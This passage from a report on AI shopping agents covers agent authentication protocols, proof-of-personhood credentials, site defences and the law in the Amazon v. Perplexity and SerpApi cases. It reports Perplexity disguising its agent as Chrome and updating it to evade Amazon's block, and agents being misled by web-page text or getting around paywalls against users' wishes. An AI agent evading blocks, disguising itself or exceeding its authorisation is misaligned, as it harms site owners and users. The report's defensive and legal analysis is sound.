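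The first signature in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is the same type that Web Bot Auth uses. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that a merchant uses the agent's public key to check that the request is authentic, unaltered and from an agent Visa has approved. Other signatures help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are using Web Bot Auth in their own schemes.

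Google's Agent Payments Protocol also records what the customer allowed. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog (2026), it uses two signed records called mandates. One covers what the customer wants to buy and on what conditions, and the other covers the amount, the payment method and the timing. If a customer approves running shoes for up to $120, a merchant can see that a $400 pair falls outside the mandate. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, announced that it had received this protocol and a related one from Mastercard, with the aim of standardising them.

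These schemes are moving from trials to real shops. Payment Expert's *Why merchants were a missing link for Visa’s agentic commerce future* (2026) reports that in July Visa announced the first live purchases by agents on several European merchants' own websites. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced a plan for purchases inside ChatGPT but gave no public launch date, according to a guide by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026).

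### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature doesn't show that the operator is honest, so a site still has to decide which operators to trust. Anyone can register a web address, publish a key there and sign requests with that key. If sites block the address, the operator can move to a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them.

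Even a trustworthy operator can't vouch for every user. Suppose two people ask the same shopping agent to log in to a shop, one with her own password and the other with a stolen one. Both visits carry the same valid signature, because the signature identifies the agent's operator, not the user.

Authority and intent are separate problems. The thief lacks the authority to use the account. A ticket hoarder may have that authority, because the account and card are his own, but he intends to use 50 friends' accounts to get around the purchase limit. A payment mandate would help against the thief, provided that only the real customer could create one, but it would do nothing about the hoarder. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the general point that knowing who a visitor is doesn't settle whether to grant access.

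An agent can also go beyond what its user wanted, either by mistake or because text on a web page misled it. Its signature is still valid in both cases.

One partial remedy is to let sites tell an agent's users apart without learning their names. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled value that stands for one user, to act against one account behind a shared agent. A hoarder blocked this way could still return under a new account unless the agent's operator makes accounts hard to get.

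Sites could also use an identifier like this to track people. If an agent sent the same value to every site, the sites could combine their records of one person's visits, so a different value for each site would be safer. Akamai suggests that tokens describing the user could help sites single out abusers, and that information about users would let site owners contact them and attract them back. Customers who accept being identified to prevent abuse may not want site owners to contact them for this purpose.

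In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a recent IETF meeting where agent identification was a recurring theme, Flanagan (2026) raises the same concern about the people agents act for. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual person, since sites could use it to profile them.

### Proving that a visitor is a person

Some designers instead try to let people prove that they are human. A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token that shows a site that a trusted issuer has checked that the holder is a real person, without revealing who they are. The issuer might look at a passport, meet the person or scan part of their body. World ID, the best-known example, launched in 2023 and uses a device that scans people's irises.

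The privacy comes from cryptography. In one method, a blind signature, the person's device chooses a random number *m* and disguises it before sending it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing *m*, and the device then removes the disguise. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the device picks another random number *r* and sends *m* × *r*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs by raising this to its secret power *d*:

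(*m* × *r*<sup>*e*</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup> = *m*<sup>*d*</sup> × *r*

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number, and the issuer chooses *e* and *d* so that raising *r* to the power *e* and then *d* gives *r* again. The device divides by *r* to get *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on *m*. A site can check the signature, but even if the site and the issuer share their records, they can't tell from the number which person received it.

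To limit each person to one account, a credential can also generate a pseudonym that is always the same on one site but different on every other site. Someone who tried to open a second account would show up under the same pseudonym.

Even so, privacy is one of the main objections. The issuer may need to keep a record of each person, such as a code derived from the iris, to stop people from enrolling twice. If that record leaks, people can't change their irises. The credential also doesn't prevent a site from recognising visitors by their IP addresses or browser fingerprints.

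Exclusion is harder to fix. Some people have no passport or suitable phone, can't travel to an enrolment point, or have an eye condition that prevents scanning. If 2 percent of a site's million customers couldn't get a credential, the site would lock out 20,000 people. It could offer them another way in, but abusers would use that too.

People can also sell or lend their credentials, and strong privacy makes this hard to detect because nobody can see where a credential has been used. Limiting each person to one account per site would still make abuse more expensive. The Latvian group's 40,000 SIM cards yielded millions of accounts across many services, but 40,000 bought identities would yield at most 40,000 accounts on any one site.

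The last objection is that if most sites accepted credentials from only two or three issuers, those issuers could set prices and decide who counts as a person online. If an issuer cancelled someone's credential by mistake, that person could lose access to much of the web at once. World ID also has a potential conflict of interest, because its co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, whose agents are among those that make such credentials seem necessary.

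A credential also proves less when its holder gives it to an AI agent. It still shows that a real person is behind the visit, but not that a person is making it. That may be enough for a ticket seller that wants to count each person as only one buyer, but not for a forum that wants only people to write posts.

A similar idea could protect the privacy of people who run bots. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that lets a site admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. It wouldn't identify people, but it also wouldn't require a public identity, as Web Bot Auth does.

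### Protecting accounts and payments from any visitor

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that sites check an agent's signature and permission when the agent provides them. But some agents work inside the customer's browser, where a site may be unable to tell them from the customer. The briefing therefore also recommends limiting the action itself, whether the visitor is a person, a script or an agent.

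| Measure | Abuse it reduces | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Credential stuffing and fake login pages | Trouble getting back in after losing a device |
| Second factor | Credential stuffing | An extra step, and no access without the phone or key |
| Limit per account | Hoarding and bulk collection | Refusal of some large but honest orders |
| Confirmation of payments | Payment fraud and agents' mistakes | Interruptions |
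| Delay | Theft through a stolen account | Waiting, even when a change is urgent |
| Monitoring after login | Stolen sessions and account takeover | Data collection and false alarms |
| Narrow permissions | Damage by a mistaken or hijacked agent | Time to set them up, and unfinished tasks |

A passkey replaces the password with a private key, which the user's device unlocks with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The site stores only the public key, so a breach gives thieves no login details to try on other sites. Fake login pages can't collect the private key either. But credential stuffing still works if the site still accepts the old password. If the site resets accounts by email, a thief who controls the user's email account can also get in.

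Multi-factor authentication stops a thief's agent that has only a stolen password, and it doesn't need to keep out agents acting for the account's real users. The personal agent on the telecom company's site completed it, probably with help from its users.

Limits per account do little when it is easy to open another account. If a seller allows two tickets per account, a fake account that costs 10 cents adds 5 cents to a hoarder's cost per ticket, while one that costs $10 adds $5. Fake account creation at DataDome's customers grew 34.5 percent in the year to June 2026. Bulk buying for resale grew 290.7 percent, but it was only 0.2 percent of malicious bot traffic.

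Confirmations cause the least trouble when sites require them only for risky actions. Cequence advises sites to add checks only for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 percent only read pages or compared products, so a shop with the same mix of visits would add no extra step to at least that share.

The confirmation must also reach the person, not the agent. An agent that can read its user's email could open a confirmation message and approve its own purchase. A prompt the user must unlock on a phone is safer, but people who get too many prompts may start approving them without reading them. Loosemore also suggests spending caps, receipts and a way to undo a transaction, which help when the user has approved something by mistake.

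A delay gives the real owner time to notice a theft. A bank might hold the first payment to a new payee for 24 hours and alert the customer through a channel the thief can't easily change. A customer who saw the alert in time could stop the payment. But if only one new payee in 200 were fraudulent, the hold would delay 199 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so the bank might apply it only to large amounts.

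Monitoring after login can catch a thief who got in with a stolen login token. For example, the site might ask for more proof of identity if an account that normally buys one item a month changes its address and orders five phones. Monitoring will also raise false alarms about customers whose habits change for innocent reasons, such as moving house.

Behaviour can also reveal attacks that ordinary bot scores miss. Cequence reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days. About 82 percent of those attempts had scores too low to trigger conventional bot detection. However, Cequence sells behavioural analysis and does not report how many real customers it blocked.

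Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even if every other defense fails. A customer who wants her receipts could give the agent a token that lets it read her orders for an hour, instead of a password that also lets it spend money. Digital Applied describes payment tokens that work for only one agent, limit how much it can spend and what it can buy, and require the user's approval above a set amount. A hijacked agent with a total limit of $100 could spend no more than that.

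The drawback is that people have to predict what a task will need. An agent with a $100 limit can't buy a $104 train ticket, and a user who finds this annoying may set the limit at $5,000. Sites also have to build these options, and until they do, many customers will share their passwords with their agents.

### DataDome's test of 21,491 sites

In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites in 15 industries. It found that 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, about a third stopped some, and only 2.4 percent stopped all ten (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

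The bots included simple programs, real browsers, and impostors using the names of AI agents. Only 5.5 percent of sites stopped all the simple bots.

Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. DataDome (2025) found that 61.2 percent of nearly 17,000 sites were unprotected and 2.8 percent fully protected. The company then added more fake AI agents and advanced bots to the test, which made it harder to stop them all, so the fall in the fully protected share from 2.8 to 2.4 percent may not mean that defences got worse. The extra bots don't explain why more sites stopped no bots, because a longer list gives a site more chances to stop at least one. But the sample also grew by more than a quarter, and the added sites may have had weaker defences.

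DataDome sells protection against the bots it tested, and its report ends by inviting readers to test their own sites and talk to its team. The report also describes more than 20,000 popular websites as "completely unprotected", but that is roughly how many sites DataDome tested. The report's own percentage works out to about 14,000 unprotected sites.

The bigger problem is that the test covered only homepages. Most homepages are meant for the public, and many sites use their defences only at login and checkout. An online shop that required a passkey for every login and a confirmation for every payment would still have counted as unprotected if all ten bots could load its homepage.

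## What the law says about agents and barriers

A customer who sends an agent past a shop's CAPTCHA to read her own orders may break the shop's terms without committing a crime. Her legal position depends on three questions: who accesses the site when an agent acts, whether the law protects the site's anti-bot control, and who is legally responsible for any harm. In August 2026 a US appeals court answered the first question largely in favour of agent developers. US courts have disagreed about the second, and few have considered the third in a case about AI agents.

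### Who accesses the site?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, provides for criminal penalties and lets victims sue. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists what a site must show to win a lawsuit. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information as a result. The site must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. That threshold is low for a large company, since two engineers who each cost $100 an hour would reach it after investigating for 25 hours.

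For years the hardest question was whether the user's or the site's authorisation counted. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures, which combined several social networks into one site, accessed Facebook accounts with their users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if its users have agreed to share their accounts, as the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

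Ropes & Gray, another law firm, describes two later rulings that narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to access information doesn't violate the Act by using it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public pages isn't access "without authorization". Neither ruling settled how the Act applies when an agent works inside a password-protected account that the customer is entitled to use.

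### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to operate in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Amazon then blocked Comet by its fingerprint and that Perplexity released an update to evade the block.

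In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. It sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The court refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold in the week it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

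On appeal, Perplexity argued that its users, not the company, accessed Amazon. Amazon compared this argument to sending a mail bomb and then blaming the postman. Perplexity objected that the analogy treated its users as mere deliverymen carrying out its instructions, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports. It instead compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout.

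The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August. The judges first interpreted "whoever", the CFAA's word for the offender, to mean a person or a company. Because the Assistant is a tool, they reasoned, only Perplexity or the user could be the one accessing Amazon.

The court chose between them by looking at how the Assistant works. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. The browser carries these out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Van Buren* treats access as entering a computer system, and the court concluded that only the user had entered Amazon's.

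The court distinguished *Power Ventures* on this basis. In that case, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the earlier judges had assumed that this was access. The new ruling holds that permission doesn't matter if the third party never accessed the platform. It doesn't overturn the principle that a platform can revoke a third party's permission.

The court also worried that a broad reading of "access" in Amazon's lawsuit could expose shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser, because the same words define the crime and the civil claim. Under the rule of lenity, courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

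Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the state law defines access more broadly and covers anyone who "causes" unauthorised access. This part of the ruling seems more open to challenge, because Perplexity's servers determine the individual steps and so arguably cause the access, even though the user's computer performs it.

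Finally, the court compared the harm to each side. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them either. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

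### How far the ruling reaches

The Ninth Circuit assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and only under two hacking laws. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for what the Assistant does. Rijo's opening claim that retailers now face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar" therefore goes too far.

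The result also depends on where the agent runs, so two agents that make the same purchase for the same customer could leave their developers in different legal positions. Many agents use a browser on the developer's cloud computers, so the developer's machine requests the page instead of the customer's. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that this design carries more legal risk.

The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on their users' computers, where sites have the most trouble telling agents from people. That could make detection harder, although cost and convenience will probably matter more to most developers.

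How much the user decides could also matter. When Amazon asked for a rehearing, it argued that users may make generic requests such as "order paper towels" and that the Assistant then accesses Amazon "under Perplexity's control" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). This argument is better than the one about the mail bomb, because when the user doesn't name a shop, the agent chooses whose computers to enter. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for a different result if a company exercises more control over its agent.

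The Ninth Circuit turned Amazon down again on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the disputed statement concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, it could undermine the fact the August ruling depended on. If not, the accusation may damage Perplexity's credibility without affecting the question of who "accessed" the store.

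Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The August ruling limits when Amazon can sue under hacking law, but it gives agents no right to access the store, so it doesn't stop Amazon from blocking them.

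### Does the law protect an anti-bot control?

A site that can't use hacking law may turn to copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work", and a separate rule bans selling tools made mainly for that purpose. Congress passed the law in 1998, largely to protect digital locks on films and music.

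The law defines access controls and circumvention broadly. A measure controls access if it ordinarily requires a visitor to supply information or go through a process "with the authority of the copyright owner" to reach the work. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

Site owners find section 1201 attractive because they don't have to show a $5,000 loss. They can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of 10,000 page requests as a separate act, the minimum would be $2 million.

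Courts have applied section 1201 to anti-bot controls. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster was likely to win its claim against a company whose software helped ticket brokers get past a CAPTCHA. The ticket pages counted as copyrighted works, and the CAPTCHA controlled access to them.

A later case, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), limits this protection. It concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically and avoided the game's bot detector. The Ninth Circuit held that the detector controlled access to the live game world, which players could reach only by connecting to the game's servers. But it didn't control access to the game's code, because players already had the code on their own disks. A measure may therefore not be protected if people can reach the same work without passing it.

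### Two lawsuits over one barrier

Two lawsuits have tested section 1201 against SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. Both concern the same anti-bot control on Google's search pages.

Reddit sued first, in New York in October 2025. It accused SerpApi and other companies of getting past Google's control to collect Reddit posts from search results, and Perplexity of using the material. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service reproduced its contents within hours. Google sued SerpApi in California that December, saying the company had taken copyrighted material from its results, including images Google licenses from others. SerpApi responded that it supplied information anyone could see in a browser without signing in.

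The California court dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July 2026, but later that month the New York court let Reddit's main claims proceed. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a violation, so Reddit still has to prove them to win.

Courts could reach different results under section 1201, partly because of the phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google runs the control but doesn't own most of the text and pictures in its results. A court could ask whether the owners had authorised Google to control access for them, or whether Google was protecting its own service. Reddit has a closer connection to the content because it hosts and licenses the posts, but its users generally keep the copyright, and the control belongs to Google.

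Courts can also disagree about what counts as controlling access. Google's control lets any person see the results for free and without an account, and tries to block only programs. One judge might see this as an access control that admits only people, as in the Ticketmaster case, while another might see it as a limit on how visitors collect material that is already public.

Neither district court has to follow the other, and the companies wrote different complaints, so the results can differ without either court rejecting the other's view of the law. The outcomes alone don't show which of these points mattered most, but they make section 1201 an uncertain basis for suing over an agent's visit, especially if the page is public and the site doesn't own the content.

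An agent that solves a CAPTCHA may not have "bypassed" it, because the agent supplies the answer the control requires. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court held that using someone else's valid password without permission wasn't circumvention, because the defendant had gone through the control as its designers intended. By the same logic, a correct CAPTCHA answer might not be circumvention either. But a CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out, and *Ticketmaster v. RMG* supports the opposite conclusion.

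### Who answers for the harm?

Contract law is the most obvious option left for sites. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Ropes & Gray, after hiQ's success on the CFAA, a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

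But contracts bind only those who agree to them. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, so a customer who uses a forbidden agent may be breaking them. Amazon could close her account, but would probably gain little from suing her over a few dollars' worth of harm. To win against an agent's developer, a site has to show that the developer itself accepted the terms, or bring another kind of claim, such as that the developer wrongfully induced customers to break them.

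Suing the developer is usually more practical because one lawsuit can affect millions of visits. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, compares Perplexity with RMG, which he understands supplied software that ticket brokers operated. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the new ruling means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

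The likely claims in the US differ by situation:

| Situation | Who is most exposed | Most likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends an agent into her own account against the shop's terms | The customer | Breach of contract |
| A thief sends an agent into someone else's account | The thief | Unauthorised access and fraud |
| A developer's cloud agent keeps entering accounts after the site objects | The developer | Possibly unauthorised access, as well as contract or tort claims |
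| An agent gets around a restriction that its user wanted it to respect | Unclear | Possibly negligence by the user or the developer |

The August ruling doesn't help someone who uses a stolen password. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a user with a stolen password does so without authorisation, whether he types it himself or gives it to an agent. The ruling arguably makes his responsibility clearer, because he can't blame the tool.

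The last situation is harder because the CFAA covers only intentional access, and a customer who asks for a report may have no idea that her agent will get around a paywall to fetch it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent can't be the offender because it isn't a person, while the developer may not have accessed anything. A prosecutor might find that nobody had the necessary intent. The site could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. In the incidents Anthropic reported, this would have been simpler, since the company both developed and ran the model.

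### The US law on ticket bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) prohibits getting around a security measure or access control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or protect the posted rules for the order of buying. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. The Act covers only tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, not other goods such as shoes or games consoles.

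Despite the Act's name, its prohibition doesn't depend on using a bot. A person could violate it by evading a limit by hand or with an AI agent. The Act prohibits circumventing the control and doesn't require proof of who accessed a computer, so it avoids much of the argument in the Amazon case. It also protects the control whether or not there is a copyrighted work behind it.

If a ticket site used a CAPTCHA to protect its queue and an honest fan's agent got past it without permission, her purchase might violate the Act's rule on buying order, even if she bought only two tickets and stayed within the limit. Regulators would have little reason to pursue one fan, but the developer of an agent that did this for 50,000 people might attract their attention.

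State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforce the BOTS Act. Ticket sellers can't sue under it. The FTC brought its first cases under the act in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties but required the brokers to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more.

In a 2025 lawsuit, the FTC accused a Maryland group of resellers of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. The accusation concerned the number of accounts, which CAPTCHAs don't measure. A control that checked each account separately might have missed the problem, because the average was 5.6 tickets per account.

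### The EU, the UK and Japan

Legislators outside the US wrote their laws in different terms, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't transfer neatly to any of them.

| Place | Unauthorised access | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Members must criminalise intentional access "without right" that gets past a security measure, except in minor cases | Traders may not resell tickets they acquired by using automation to get around purchase limits |
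| UK | A crime to make a computer perform a function with intent to gain access, knowing that the access is unauthorised | A crime to use software to buy more than the limit for financial gain |
| Japan | A crime to enter another person's login without permission, or data that evades a login restriction | A crime to resell certain tickets above their original price as a business without the organiser's consent |

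The EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems is the clearest about terms of service. Its recitals, which guide how courts interpret it, state that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. A customer whose agent only breaks a shop's rule against automation should be safe from prosecution under the directive. If the agent also gets past a technical barrier such as a CAPTCHA, the customer's position is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether the barrier is a "security measure".

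Copyright law in the EU and the UK also protects technical measures, and raises a question similar to that in the SerpApi cases. EU Directive 2001/29 covers technology designed to prevent or restrict the use of a work without the rights holder's authorisation. A paywall fits that description better than a filter that admits every human reader.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may reach agent developers more easily than the CFAA does. It applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to secure or enable access. It could therefore cover a company whose servers send click instructions to a customer's browser, even if they never contact an online shop's servers. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew the access was unauthorised. A letter from the shop would help prove this, but the company could reply that the customer was entitled to give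 permission for her own account.

Japan's law on unauthorised computer access is clearer on that last question. Its offence of using another person's login doesn't apply if either the site's administrator or the account's authorised user has consented, so it doesn't seem to apply when a customer gives an agent her own password. The offence targets conduct such as using bought passwords, which police say the teenagers in the Rakuten Mobile case did. The law defines access controls by the codes that identify a user. A CAPTCHA doesn't identify anyone, so it probably doesn't count as one.

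Japan's ticket law, in force since 2019, regulates resale, not the method of purchase. A scalper can break it even if he queued overnight for the tickets, while a fan can have an agent buy a ticket for her own use without breaking it. The law is simpler to enforce because police don't have to prove how someone got past a website's defences, but it doesn't help sites overwhelmed by automated buyers.

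### What each side wants from the law

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to leave when a site refuses them. It compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which need to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon also told GeekWire that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

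The delivery comparison only partly works, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's food to the app's own customers, while a shopping agent acts inside an account the customer already has with the shop. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it runs its own shopping assistant. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents buy things.

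Developers argue that an agent is only the user's tool, like her browser. That doesn't justify hiding the agent. But if a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers who identify their agents honestly lose users who shop there to developers who don't.

Open-web advocates are concerned about people other than shoppers. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would chill public-interest journalism and research. EFF argues that large companies often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make helpful tools for users. The browser maker Mozilla signed EFF's own brief, which supplied the technical description that the court found clearest. A ruling that held browser makers responsible for their users' visits could have affected Mozilla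 too.

Moving the dispute from hacking law to contract law would remove the threat of prison for ordinary users, but advocates would still have concerns. Goldman warns that if sites respond to the ruling with more contractual restrictions, people could face legal risk for everyday browsing unless they check the terms of every service they visit. He accepts that site operators need legal backing against hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

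Congress or a state could require agents to identify their operators truthfully and forbid large shops from refusing an identified agent that a customer has authorised for her own account. Amazon would get the transparency it asks for but could no longer refuse these agents, while developers would gain access in exchange for no longer disguising them. Such a law would still have to set out what happens when an identified agent causes damage, and how a shop can check that the customer authorised it.
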